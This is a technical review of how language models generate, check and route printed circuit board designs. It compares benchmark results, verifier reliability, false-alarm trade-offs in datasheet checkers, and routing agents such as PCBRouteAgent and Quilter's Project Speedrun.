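The chip records made the largest difference. Without them, Gemma presumably had to recall which pin does what on dozens of chips. Simpler records that left out the pin roles gave 77.6% overall and 36.1% on hard tasks, so most of the benefit came from basic information about the components. Giving the model the exact location of each fault also mattered a lot. A model told only that its circuit has failed has to search the whole design for the mistake, and on these figures it did no better overall than one that started again each time. The choice of which draft to repair mattered much less, since always repairing the most promising one gave 78.4%.

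### What a rule check can miss

These pass rates are only as reliable as the verifier. To test it, Zou and colleagues took 150 circuits it had accepted and 150 it had rejected. A circuit-board designer with more than ten years' experience judged them without knowing the verifier's decisions. The designer found faults in 10 of the accepted circuits, a false-accept rate of 6.7%, and approved 4 of the rejected ones, a false-reject rate of 2.7%.

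The two therefore agreed on 286 of the 300 circuits, or 95.3%. Because the verifier had accepted exactly half the sample, chance would have produced 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.953 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. As a precaution, the researchers subtract the 6.7% from their results, which lowers GPT-5.4's score on the 62 tasks from 94.0% to 87.3%. The agreement is good evidence that the verifier applies its rules much as an engineer would, although it comes from one engineer, who read the circuits but didn't build them.

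An ordinary electrical rule check would have missed many faulty circuits. When the researchers used only the verifier's electrical layer, 98.3% of circuits for easy tasks passed, compared with 88.1% under all five layers. For medium and hard tasks, 84.9% passed the electrical layer alone and 72.4% passed all five. The extra 10 to 13 percentage points are circuits that have no basic electrical fault but break a rule about pin roles, supporting parts or circuit arrangement. The logger with its data and clock pins swapped would be one of them.

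All five layers together check only the structure of a circuit. They don't simulate it or test for heat and radio interference. A logger whose sensor drains the battery too quickly could still pass, because every pin would be connected correctly. The researchers had one design built, a 5,000-watt power converter. An engineer spent about two hours on the layout, and the finished board met its specification the first time it was switched on. That shows the output can lead to a working product, but one board isn't enough to show how often it would.

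CircuitLM has a wider gap between circuits that follow the rules and circuits that work. Al Hasan and colleagues tested it on 100 requests for hobby-style electronics, such as motor controllers and sensor projects. Its agents identify the parts needed, look up their pins in a library of just over 70 components, plan the circuit and write out the connections. If a part isn't in the library, the system stops and asks for human help, which counts as a failure. It doesn't send errors back for repair.

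The researchers scored each circuit twice. Their own rule checker passed a circuit if it had no fault that would damage the board or stop it working. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not designed any of the circuits, to score them on the same scale, taking into account whether each circuit would do its job. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the designer, 88% of circuits passed the rule checker and 53% passed Claude's review. With Meta's Llama 3.3, the figures were 84% and 21%.

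Many of the extra faults were in communication links. Two chips on a serial link each have a transmit pin (TX) and a receive pin (RX), and each TX pin must connect to the other chip's RX pin. Some circuits joined TX to TX, so neither chip would receive the other's data. In other circuits, a 3.3-volt signal drove a relay that needed 5 volts. On the hardest requests, Gemini passed the rule checker 92% of the time but the second test only 40% of the time. On easy requests, it passed the rule checker 90% of the time, which suggests that the checker hardly measured what makes a request difficult.

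Three electrical engineers reviewed a sample of the language model's verdicts on the other model's work, and their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.78. Models may be better at reading circuits than at designing them. In *PCB-QA*, Srinivasan (2026) asked four models questions about connections, datasheets and simulation data, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered 93% correctly when the design was in a structured text format. That rate is per question, though, and a complete board review involves many questions.

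CircuitLM's agents added little to the quality of the designs. When the researchers gave Gemini the whole component library in a single prompt and asked for a circuit directly, it passed 84% and 51% of the time, nearly as often as with the full system. The agents mainly reduced the amount of text the model had to process, from 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per request to about 3,000. That would matter more with a library of thousands of parts, which might not fit into one prompt.

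### Training a model on schematics

PCBSchemaGen, pcbGPT and CircuitLM all use general-purpose models without further training. In *SchGen*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead took a small model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download, and trained it further on 2,105 schematics. These were based mainly on designs from SparkFun, a company that sells electronics to hobbyists. Many of the designs were available only as pictures, so a larger model redrew them in KiCad and people corrected its mistakes.

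The researchers also had SchGen's model write short Python commands instead of KiCad files, which record the exact coordinates of every symbol and wire along with a lot of formatting. The commands place each symbol relative to a central component and connect pins by name, so joining a sensor's data pin to the processor takes one command and no coordinates. Experts judged that 60.5% of a sample of the model's circuits would work, compared with only 3% when the researchers trained the same model on raw KiCad files.

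GPT-5.2, using the same commands without the extra training, produced working circuits 50% of the time. SchGen also led on a simpler measure, with 82% of its circuits running without program errors and showing no critical faults in KiCad's electrical rule check, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2. Neither model had a chance to repair its work.

SchGen's lead didn't carry over to designs from elsewhere. On 988 samples from 20 GitHub projects, GPT-5.2 produced valid circuits 77% of the time and SchGen 66%. Both models' netlists overlapped with the originals by about 41%. The researchers had turned each schematic into four training samples, with different wording and reasoning, and then chosen 500 samples at random for the first test. Unless they kept all versions of a design together, SchGen may have trained on some of the test circuits, which could explain part of its lead. The GitHub result is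 therefore the safer basis for comparison, and it gives little reason to prefer a small specialised model to a large general one, except that the small one is cheaper to run.

### Why the results range from 8% to 94%

The tests at both extremes of the range included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced wholly correct designs 5.16% of the time in HWE-Bench and passing designs 94.3% of the time on PCBSchemaGen's 62 tasks. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the researchers set up the tests.

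| Test | Tasks | Repairs | Meaning of "pass" | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWE-Bench (Qiu and colleagues) | 300 whole projects | None | Passes static rules and simulation, and works as a whole | 8.15% |
| PCBSchemaGen (Zou and colleagues) | 62 and 165 circuits with required parts named | Up to 3 | Obeys five layers of structural rules | 94.3% and 79.3% |
| pcbGPT (King and colleagues) | 20 circuits | Repeated, up to a limit | Matches a reference circuit | 90% |
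| SchGen (Luo and colleagues) | 100 circuits judged by experts | None | Experts expect it to work | 60.5% |
| CircuitLM (Al Hasan and colleagues) | 100 hobby-style requests | None | No serious fault found by rules, or by a second model | 88% or 53% |

One reason is that the circuits differ in size. The 62 circuits in PCBSchemaGen's set have between 2 and 54 active pins, while most HWE-Bench projects have more than 50 pins and many have over 100. If each connection has a 99% chance of being correct, a circuit with 30 connections has a 74% chance of being entirely correct, and one with 100 has a 37% chance.

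The models also had different amounts of help. Both tests supplied datasheet information as structured text, but PCBSchemaGen also named the required parts and gave the model a sample program and specific design advice. Its prompt for hard tasks includes an instruction to put at least eight capacitors across the main supply of certain power circuits, and a note that the verifier will check for them. An engineer might well give a colleague the same advice, but it makes the task easier than working from a description alone.

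Repairs also account for a large part of the difference. PCBSchemaGen's pass rate, averaged over the 11 models that attempted the 62 tasks, rose from 39.2% on the first attempt to 65.6% after up to three repairs. HWE-Bench allowed no repairs after the first complete netlist. Engineers rarely work without revising, so a benchmark without repairs probably understates how useful a model would be in an ordinary design tool.

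A pass covers less in PCBSchemaGen, however. A circuit can obey all the structural rules and still produce the wrong voltage, an error that HWE-Bench's simulation is meant to catch. The published results don't show how much of the range comes from this difference and how much from size, help or repairs. Running PCBSchemaGen's circuits through a simulation, or letting the HWE-Bench models correct their errors, would help to separate these causes.

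The results of PCBSchemaGen and pcbGPT are encouraging, and they are more relevant to an engineer who has already chosen the main chips and wants a draft of a modest circuit to review. HWE-Bench is closer to the task of someone who wants to describe a whole product and send the result to a factory without review, and the models it tested were nowhere near good enough for that.

All these models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores probably understate what language models can do now. Models improved quickly over the period of the tests. In pcbGPT, a version of GPT-5.1 from November 2025 passed 60% of its runs overall and 12% of those on hard tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, which was available by April 2026, passed 90% and 72% on the same tasks with the same tools. HWE-Bench can still measure a lot of further improvement, but PCBSchemaGen's 62 tasks can measure very little,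 because the best models fail only about 6% of the time and roughly the same share of the verifier's acceptances are wrong.

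## Checking a schematic against datasheets

Someone has to check a schematic, whether an engineer, a solver or a language model drew it. Engineers usually start with the electrical rule check (ERC), because their ECAD tool includes one and it runs quickly. It finds only faults that software can recognise without knowing what the circuit is for, such as unconnected pins and accidentally joined nets.

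### What an electrical rule check misses

An ERC can't verify that a connection is the one the component's manufacturer recommends. In an example from Dumont and colleagues, the check confirms that a microcontroller's reset pin connects to something, but not that it connects to the reset circuit shown in the datasheet.

Wrong resistor values also go unnoticed. Suppose a board has a 12-volt supply and chips that need 3.3 volts. The engineer adds an adjustable voltage regulator and sets its output with two resistors. R1 connects the regulator's output to its feedback pin, and R2 connects the feedback pin to ground. The regulator adjusts its output until the feedback pin reaches Vref, a fixed reference voltage given in the datasheet.

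If Vref is 0.8 volts and R2 is 10 kΩ, the current through R2 is 0.8 ÷ 10,000 = 80 microamps. Almost no current enters the feedback pin, so the same 80 microamps flow through R1. If R1 is 31.6 kΩ, the voltage across it is 2.53 volts, which brings the output to 3.33 volts. The general formula is:

output = Vref × (1 + R1/R2)

The table compares the correct circuit with two faulty ones. In the last row, the engineer replaced the regulator with a similar part that has a higher reference voltage but forgot to change the resistors.

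| Circuit | Vref | R1 | R2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 V | 31.6 kΩ | 10 kΩ | 3.33 V |
| Resistors swapped | 0.8 V | 10 kΩ | 31.6 kΩ | 1.05 V |
| Different regulator | 1.2 V | 31.6 kΩ | 10 kΩ | 4.99 V |

The chips won't start at 1.05 volts, and 4.99 volts could destroy them. The electrical rules check (ERC) passes all three circuits because every pin is connected and no outputs clash. The parts list includes the resistor values, but the reference voltage is in the datasheet, so a program needs both to calculate the voltage.

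A circuit simulation would reveal the wrong voltage if someone built a model of the regulator and set up the test. Dumont and colleagues argue that this takes too much time on complex boards. Siemens sells schematic analysis software that checks logic voltages, looks for swapped I2C wires and compares component symbols with datasheets, so their claim that existing tools can't verify connections against datasheets is too sweeping. The Siemens software would probably catch the vaccine logger's swapped data and clock pins. But someone has to prepare a component model before software of this kind can check a new part, while a language model can work from the datasheet itself.

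### What AVE does

Dina wrote at the launch that AVE's agents compare a schematic with the datasheets and the customer's design rules, and that AVE then reviews their findings and drops those that don't hold up before it reports to the engineer.

The customer's rules cover choices that a datasheet leaves open. For example, a manufacturer may allow a capacitor rated for 10 volts to run at 10 volts, while a company that wants its products to last longer may require one rated for 20 volts.

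Circuit Mind has published little about how the agents do this work. An important question is whether AVE can use ACE's component library or reads each datasheet afresh. The library would give it information that people have already checked, at least for the parts included. If it reads each datasheet, it can handle more parts, but a misread table could cause it to miss a fault or report one that doesn't exist.

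### How AllSpice built a similar checker

AllSpice describes its own checker, DRCY, in more detail. The paper that Dumont and colleagues published in March 2026 shows one way to build such a tool, though AVE may work quite differently.

AllSpice's platform first converts the ECAD file into structured text that lists the components, pins and nets. An agent then sorts the components on each page into groups that work together. It would put the regulator, its two resistors and its capacitors in one group, and a microcontroller and its clock crystal in another. The agent groups them because a whole page could exceed the amount of text the model can handle, and unrelated parts would make its checks less accurate.

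Next, the software looks up each part number in the distributor DigiKey's database or the customer's libraries and downloads the datasheet. One agent selects the pages with pin descriptions, electrical limits and sample circuits, and another condenses them into a short record.

A "critic" agent scores each record out of 10. Coverage of the pins counts for 40% of the score, completeness of the component's features for 25%, information on how to use the part for 20%, and typical circuits for 15%. A record that gets 9 for everything except the pins, where it gets 4, would score:

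0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.20 × 9 + 0.15 × 9 = 7.0

If the score is below a limit the operator can set, the software tries another source for the datasheet, making up to five attempts in all. It keeps the best record and stores it for seven days so that other reviews can use it.

These criteria mostly measure how much information the record contains. A record that lists every pin but swaps two of the numbers could still score well unless the critic detected the error, and every review that used the stored record would repeat that error. By default, DRCY also extracts the facts with a weaker and cheaper language model than the one it uses to review the circuit.

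The review runs several times in parallel. Each agent receives the schematic, the records for one group of components and a checklist, and gives a verdict on each pin. Their verdicts may differ because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A separate agent then combines the findings. It assigns more confidence to a finding that several reviews share, and it checks a finding from only one review against the schematic and datasheets before including it.

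An example with invented numbers shows why this can help. Suppose each review has a 70% chance of finding a particular fault and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a particular sound connection. If three reviews make their mistakes independently, the chances are:

| | One review | At least one of three | At least two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fault | 70% | 97% | 78% |
| Raises the false alarm | 5% | 14% | 0.7% |

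Keeping every finding catches the most faults but nearly triples the false alarms. Keeping only findings that at least two reviews share removes most false alarms but misses many of the extra faults. DRCY's method is a compromise, since it can keep a finding from one review if the finding passes a further check. The benefit will be smaller in practice because the reviews aren't fully independent. They all use the same datasheet record, so if it gives the wrong reference voltage, they may all make the same mistake.

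Finally, another agent groups errors that have the same cause. For example, two swapped pins on one chip can make every component connected to them appear faulty, but the engineer needs only one comment about the swap.

DRCY typically takes less than 20 minutes to review a ten-page schematic with 50 to 100 different components. When an engineer revises the design, DRCY can review just the pages that changed.

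### DRCY's published results

AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* describes a fault like the one in the regulator example. An engineer had labelled a regulator's output as 1.8 volts, but its resistors would have set a different voltage. DRCY took the reference voltage from the datasheet, calculated the output and suggested a standard resistor value that would correct the voltage. On another board, it found that two pins used for programming and testing a microcontroller were connected to the wrong nets.

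Dumont's *Under the hood*, updated in October 2026, gives a third example, in which a circuit had 310 nanofarads of capacitance but the datasheet called for 10 microfarads, about 32 times as much. An electrical rule check (ERC) would have passed the circuit because the capacitors were there, even though the capacitance was too low.

AllSpice chose these examples, so they show what DRCY can find but not how often it succeeds. The March paper doesn't report how often DRCY misses errors or raises false alarms. It describes a live demonstration on a board with deliberate connection errors, but doesn't report how many DRCY found.

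Dumont acknowledges that some findings will be wrong, especially on unfinished designs. DRCY cites a datasheet page for every finding, so an engineer can check the evidence without searching the whole document. Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), an article contributed by the company E-Sharp, also argues that engineers need to be able to trace an AI tool's conclusions to the schematic and parts list. Engineers still have to read each false alarm, but a citation helps them dismiss it faster.

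### Why self-review matters

Even a low rate of false alarms can make most of a checker's warnings wrong, because a schematic has far more correct connections than faulty ones. As an invented example that doesn't describe AVE or DRCY, suppose a schematic has 1,000 connections, five of them faulty. A checker that catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the correct connections would report four real faults and about 20 false alarms.

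It finds four real faults and raises 0.02 × 995 = 19.9, or about 20, false alarms. Only four of its 24 warnings are real. Now suppose a second pass removes 90% of the false warnings and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. The averages change as follows:

| | First pass only | After second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real warnings | 4 | 3.8 |
| False warnings | 20 | 2 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 17% | 66% |
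| Share of faults caught | 80% | 76% |

The report is now much more useful because about two thirds of its warnings are real, but it omits some faults that the first pass found.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how engineers treat the longer report. If they spend ten minutes on each warning and judge them all correctly, the second pass saves about three hours per board. Over five boards, it saves 15 hours but loses one real fault. If nobody else catches that fault, a respin could cost far more than the time saved. *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) cites an industry average of $44,000 per respin. A team whose engineers are patient enough to judge every warning correctly would therefore be better off without the second pass.

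Engineers may stop paying attention when five out of six warnings are wrong. The second pass helps them catch more faults if they would mistakenly dismiss more than 5% of the correct warnings in the longer report and none in the shorter one. Ur Rehman, who works for the board-design company Diode, argues that a bad AI reviewer is worse than none because engineers then have to review its review. A checker could avoid some of the trade-off by listing the findings it dropped separately, so that engineers could consult them for an especially expensive board.

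The second pass also needs some independence from the first, because it may confirm a false finding if it works from the same mistaken datasheet record. Some developers use conventional software for part of the work. BV Circuits, which sells another schematic checker, combines AI with fixed algorithms and a checklist of common mistakes, but warns that its tool will miss some faults and raise some false alarms. Fixed rules, like those in the verifier that Zou and colleagues built for PCBSchemaGen, at least produce the same result each time.

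### How well models answer questions about boards

PCB-QA, the set of questions Srinivasan published in June 2026, tests some of the skills a checker needs. It contains 480 yes-or-no questions about eight open-source projects, from a fan controller with 25 components to a farming robot with 262. A third of the questions concern connections, such as whether a chip connects to ground. Another third require a fact from a datasheet, such as a maximum temperature, and the rest concern voltages and currents from a simulation.

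The models received each design either as KiCad's exported files or in a structured text format that leaves out details such as the position of each symbol. The last column of the table shows how often each model, given the structured format, answered yes when that was correct.

| Model | KiCad files | Structured text | "Yes" answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 86% | 93% | 92% |
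| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 55% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 84% | 78% |

The results imply that a program that always answered yes would score about 65%. GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama scored lower than that with the KiCad files. They did much better with the structured text, which suggests that the file format caused much of the difficulty.

PDF drawings gave even worse results. On a quarter of the questions, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 43% with PDFs and 88% with structured text. Some of those questions needed simulation results that a drawing doesn't contain, but with PDFs the model scored only 57% even on questions about connections. A team that uploads a PDF of its schematic to a chatbot will therefore probably get a much less reliable review than if it gave the same model the design files.

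Datasheet questions were the hardest for the models in the structured-text test. This matters for AVE and DRCY, whose main purpose is to compare circuits with datasheets. But part of the problem may be the way the test supplied the datasheets. A program cut each one into pieces of about 500 characters and retrieved those that seemed most relevant to the question. A table can easily lose its column headings that way, so a model may receive a number with no indication of what it refers to.

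The models' most common mistake was answering no when the correct answer was yes, which in a checker could mean reporting that a required connection is missing when it is there. Gemini, the best of the four, made this mistake on 8% of the questions whose answer was yes. At that rate, a checker that asked one such question about each of 1,000 correct connections would raise 80 false alarms. PCB-QA's questions differ too much from a real review to predict the actual number, and stronger models were available by the end of 2026. But 93% accuracy per question is too low for a checker that accepts every answer without verifying it.

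### Giving the model fewer facts and explicit checks

Qiao and Dick, at the University of Michigan, got much better results by changing how the model uses datasheets. Their system, DEVICES, checks whether components are compatible before anyone draws the schematic. The engineer supplies the datasheets and describes in plain English which components connect.

The system stores each fact from a datasheet with the conditions and part versions it applies to. For each connection, it selects written instructions for which facts to compare and how. For two chips on an I2C link, for example, it compares their voltages, clock speeds and the current their pins can absorb. The language model picks the relevant facts, looking at no more than 20 at a time, and writes a short Python program to compare them. The model selects facts by identification number instead of copying them, so it can't accidentally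 change a value at that stage.

The researchers tested this on seven designs with 34 datasheets, 1,210 pages in all, and compared it with two simpler methods.

| Method | Checks done correctly |
|---|---|
| Upload the datasheets and ask whether the parts are compatible | 14.9% |
| Upload the datasheets with the written instructions | 62.7% |
| DEVICES | 97.5% |

A check counted as correct only if the model used the right facts, followed the right procedure and reached the right conclusion. The simplest method therefore lost marks for omitting checks it hadn't been asked to make, so its score of 14.9% doesn't mean that 85% of its conclusions were wrong. The second method is a fairer comparison because it had the same instructions as DEVICES. It sometimes combined facts that didn't belong together, such as the current limit for one type of pin and the voltage limits for another.

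In one design with five datasheets, the simpler methods gave the model about 223,000 tokens of text, while DEVICES used about 18,000 across six separate questions. The results support DRCY's general approach of dividing the board into groups and extracting the relevant facts first, but they don't measure how well DRCY does this.

At 97.5% accuracy, about one check in 40 is still wrong. DEVICES also reads only text. It can't handle switching regulators, a common and efficient type, because manufacturers usually show their efficiency in graphs.

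### A test with planted errors

The driver-assistance company comma.ai published a more realistic test of board review, *harness_tester_challenge* (2024). Its engineers designed a board for testing car wiring and deliberately put serious faults in the schematic, the layout and the software that runs on the board. They then invited people to find the faults.

Diode tried its AI reviewer on the challenge. Diode's chief technology officer converted the design into the company's own language for describing boards and gave the reviewer a few prompts. According to Ur Rehman, the reviewer found 22 bugs and won the $1,000 prize. Its report lists 24 bugs, including 18 critical ones. The two extra bugs may have been false alarms, duplicates or real faults that didn't count towards the total.

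This is better evidence than an example chosen by the vendor, because another company designed the board and planted the faults. But neither company has published the full list of faults, to avoid spoiling the challenge, so readers can't calculate what share the reviewer found. The total of 22 also includes layout and software faults, which AVE's datasheet check isn't designed to find. And the board had been public since May 2024, so a model's training data could have included discussions of it.

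### Testing a checker on past designs

Dumont advises teams to run DRCY on one of their own boards and count the useful and useless findings. That gives an idea of how common false alarms are, but the team can count missed faults only if it already knows what they are. Old boards that needed a respin are therefore especially useful, because a checker that finds their faults is catching problems that the team's human reviewers missed.

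The team could run the test like this:

1. Find the schematic exactly as it was when the board went to the factory, and list the faults that engineers discovered later.
2. Leave out faults that a datasheet check couldn't reveal, such as a badly placed component or a memory chip that is too small because nobody specified how long the device must record, a gap in requirements that Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* discusses.
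3. Remove comments, later versions and review notes that would give away the answers.
4. Run the ERC, then run the checker at least three times with the same settings.
5. Ask an engineer to judge every warning and record how long it takes.

The third step is easy to get wrong. DRCY can use patterns from a team's past reviews, and AVE uses the customer's design rules. If the customer wrote a rule after an expensive mistake, AVE should find that mistake easily, but that would be weak evidence that it can find a new one. The team can run the test with and without such rules to see how much they affect the results.

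Running the checker on the corrected version of each board is also worthwhile. The checker should flag the resistors in the old version but not in the corrected one. If it flags both, it may be warning about every regulator. Any other warnings on the corrected board are probably false alarms, but an engineer should still look at them, since a board can work for years with a fault that appears only in hot weather.

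Testing a checker on a few old boards won't give a precise measure of how many faults it catches. If it finds 16 of 20 known faults, its score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. Most teams have fewer than 100 documented faults, so they may need to plant more in copies of working designs. They could swap a regulator's resistors, exchange the data and clock pins of a sensor, or substitute a chip with a different voltage limit.

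Planted faults tend to be the kind that engineers already think to look for, so the team should report them separately from the faults that caused real respins. The team should also set aside some boards to test later versions of the checker, because suppliers change their language models and prompts, and a board already used to adjust the checker's settings is no longer a fair test.

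## Getting from a checked schematic to a working board

A schematic can pass the electrical rule check (ERC), match every datasheet and still lead to a product that doesn't do its job. In July 2026 Electronic Specifier described one such schematic, a draft for a small battery-powered audio recorder. The brief asked for a device that captures speech continuously, stores it, sends it to a phone over Bluetooth and supports "real-time transcription". The draft connects a processor with a built-in radio to a digital microphone, a 1-gigabit memory chip, a battery charger and a voltage regulator, all of which are reasonable choices.

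### Requirements nobody stated

The memory holds 134,217,728 bytes. Uncompressed speech, sampled 16,000 times a second at two bytes per sample, takes 32,000 bytes a second, so the recording time is:

134,217,728 ÷ 32,000 = 4,194 seconds, or about 70 minutes

The real figure is a little lower because the file system also needs space. Seventy minutes is plenty for a doctor who dictates notes between patients, but far too short for someone who wants to record an eight-hour working day. The brief doesn't identify the user. Eight hours of the same audio would fill 922 million bytes, so the designer would need to use about seven times as much memory or compress the audio to a seventh of its size. Compression takes processor time, which drains the battery faster.

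A bigger omission is where the "real-time transcription" happens. The recorder needs a much more powerful processor if it transcribes the speech itself. If the phone or a cloud service does it, the recorder's radio may have to send 256,000 bits per second for as long as someone is talking, and the battery has to power that transmission.

An engineer drawing the schematic by hand might stop at the memory chip and ask how long the recordings are. Software can assume a length and produce a drawing that looks finished, which makes the assumption easy to overlook. A datasheet check like AVE's wouldn't catch a wrong assumption, since the memory is connected correctly and works as its manufacturer describes. The engineer would also have to give the checker the required recording time.

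### What depends on the case and the firmware

Other faults in the recorder would come from things a schematic barely shows. The schematic can correctly show the antenna, a small chip, and its one connection to the radio, but the antenna's range also depends on how close it sits to the edge of the board, how much copper surrounds it and what the case is made of. A nearby magnet or piece of metal can spoil that range. The case needs a hole that lines up with the microphone's opening, or recorded speech will be muffled. The connector for loading the processor's program can also end up out of reach once the case is closed.

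Short peaks of current are harder to notice because they hardly affect the average. Suppose the radio draws an extra 20 milliamps for one millisecond every second. That adds only 20 microamps to the average, which looks harmless in a battery calculation. But if the regulator takes 10 microseconds to respond, a capacitor next to the chip has to supply the current in the meantime, and its voltage falls:

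voltage drop = current × time ÷ capacitance

With 10 microfarads the drop is 0.02 volts, about 1% of the recorder's 1.8-volt supply. With 1 microfarad it is 0.2 volts, or 11%, which could reset the processor. These numbers are invented, but the recorder's radio, memory and audio processing can all draw current at once, and the firmware (the program on the processor) controls whether they do.

The firmware may also control a switch that turns off power to part of the circuit. While the processor is starting up, its pins don't yet control anything, so a resistor has to hold the switch on or off. If the processor itself got its power through the switch and the resistor held the switch off, the recorder would never start.

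### Placement and routing

ACE left layout to other software when EEJournal previewed it in 2024. The uses Cox listed in February 2026 were still circuit architecture, schematic generation and initial verification. Layout may be one of the stages Circuit Mind plans to add.

Layout involves placing the components and routing the tracks between their copper pads. A track blocked by another on the same layer can pass through a **via**, a small plated hole, to a different layer. Each track takes up space that later ones might need, so the routing order matters.

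The ECAD tool then runs a **design rule check** (DRC), which looks for faults such as tracks that are too thin or too close together. The factory needs a board that passes, but the check mainly covers geometry. For example, a copper track 100 millimetres long, 0.15 millimetres wide and 0.035 millimetres thick may satisfy the rule for minimum width. But its resistance is about a third of an ohm, so if it carries one amp from a 3.3-volt supply to a chip, the chip receives only about 3 volts.

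### How well AI agents route boards

In July 2026 researchers at LG AI Research released a system that lets AI agents route boards in KiCad. *PCBWORLD* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent chooses a net, starts at a pad and asks for a track to a particular point. KiCad draws the track, going around obstacles or pushing other tracks aside, and returns the updated board along with any rule violations. The components stay where the original designer put them, so the system tests only routing.

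The collection has 679 open-source boards with their tracks removed. Small boards have up to 31 pads, medium ones up to 100, and the largest has 2,103. A board gets a "clean pass" only if every connection is complete and the DRC finds no errors. Each agent made five attempts at a board, and the researchers kept the one that had improved most on this score:

score = −(f + w₁L + w₂V)

Here L is the total length of track, V is the number of vias, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and f is a penalty for broken rules, large enough to outweigh the other two terms.

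GPT-5.4 got a clean pass on 65% of 99 small boards and on none of ten medium ones. It depended heavily on feedback. It passed only 19% of the small boards when it had to plan all its moves in advance, and 2% when it wrote the coordinates of the copper directly. Freerouting, a free conventional autorouter, passed 80% of the small boards and 78% of the medium ones. A small neural network that the researchers had trained by trial and error on artificial boards passed 86% of the small boards and 45% of the medium ones. It took about two seconds for a small board, compared with almost four minutes for GPT-5.4. Song and colleagues left the large boards for future research.

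In November Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PCBRouteAgent*, got much better results by giving the language model less to do:

1. A conventional program works out which pads to join, puts the shortest nets first and gives each connection a rough corridor across the board.
2. KiCad's router draws the tracks inside the corridors and tries detours when something blocks the way.
3. If a connection still fails, the language model receives pictures of the original board and a report of where the track got stuck. It can then change the corridor, the layer or the order, and the router tries again.

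The table shows how often each method got a clean pass, counting one scored result per board.

| Method | 99 small boards | 10 medium boards | 10 large boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.9% | 100% | 40% |
| PCBRouteAgent without a language model | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Freerouting | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 in PCBWorld | 42% | 0% | not tested |
| Original human layouts | 100% | 100% | 90% |

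The figures for GPT-5.4 and Freerouting on small and medium boards are lower than before because they come from single attempts. PCBRouteAgent had some advantage on the medium boards because the researchers repeated runs in which the model gave no usable response. On the large boards, PCBRouteAgent beat Freerouting by one board, too small a difference to mean much.

The language model was most useful for the last few connections. Without it, the system completed 89% of the connections on the medium boards but didn't finish any board. The model is also cheap to use this way. With the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the system needed 172 requests for all 247 boards in the study (128 of them artificial), which cost $4.77 in total. An agent that called Haiku for every move needed 22,529 requests and passed far fewer boards.

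On the large boards, PCBRouteAgent completed an average of 94.9% of the connections, yet six of the ten boards failed. These boards average about 118 connections each, so small failure rates add up, as they do in schematics. On one board the agent completed 70 of 83 connections. It had routed a sensor's power track first, which later blocked the sensor's clock and data wires, the same two wires that the vaccine logger needs. The repair step couldn't solve the problem because it kept the power track in place, whereas a human engineer would probably have moved it.

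One of the medium boards passed the checks despite a flaw in its USB routing. A USB cable carries data on two wires with opposite signals, and designers normally run the two tracks side by side at equal length. The original designer had made both 30.25 millimetres long. PCBRouteAgent routed them separately, at 34.03 and 36.49 millimetres, because its instructions didn't mark them as a pair.

The board may still work. A signal travels roughly 150 millimetres along a track in a nanosecond, so the extra 2.46 millimetres delays the signal on one wire by about 0.016 nanoseconds, while each bit on this kind of USB link lasts 83 nanoseconds. On a fast memory chip that transfers three billion bits a second on each wire, the same delay would take up about 5% of the time for each bit. The separation between the wires is more of a concern, because the two signals cancel each other's radio interference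 only when they run close together. Zhang and colleagues didn't build the board, and they write that it still needs electrical testing.

### Project Speedrun

Quilter, which sells automatic layout software, went further and had its boards made. In 2025 it redid the layout of an existing design from the chip maker NXP, a small Linux computer with 843 components and 5,141 pins. The computer has two boards: a dense module with the processor and memory, and a larger baseboard with the connectors.

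Engineers did a good deal of work before the software started. According to Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), they converted NXP's files to Altium Designer and marked the nets that carry high currents or fast signals. They drew the board outline, fixed the connectors in place and assigned each group of components to a region of the baseboard. They aimed to keep NXP's schematic unchanged, so that any fault would come from the layout.

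The software then spent 27 hours on the baseboard, placing just over 500 components and completing 98.4% of the routing, according to Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025). The processor module was much harder. Engineers placed its components themselves, following the original design, and drew some of the tracks that lead out from under the largest chips. Early runs completed only 60–70% of the routing. Quilter's developers kept improving the software and rerunning it each night, until a 15-hour run reached 98.7%.

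| | Baseboard | Processor module |
|---|---|---|
| Who placed the components | Software, within regions chosen by engineers | Engineers |
| Software's final run | 27 hours | 15 hours |
| Human cleanup | 12 hours | 26.5 hours |
| Quote for layout by hand | 238 hours | 190 hours |

Quilter's summary page, *Project Speedrun*, is less exact. It gives 27 hours for the whole layout and describes both boards as "placed and routed by Quilter". Electronics Lab's *Engineer Designs a Computer in One Week With Quilter’s “Physics-Driven” AI* calls the layout "fully autonomous", which is wrong for the module and an exaggeration for the baseboard.

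Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that engineers cleaning up the layout enlarged the copper areas that carry power, which meant moving other tracks. They also moved a coil next to the voltage converter it belongs to. They spent much of the time matching the lengths of fast signal tracks, because the software had not accounted for the extra delay when a signal passes through a via. Some of this work comes late in a manual layout too. On a similar processor module, a designer writing for Altium left the power areas and the delay matching until after routing the signal layers.

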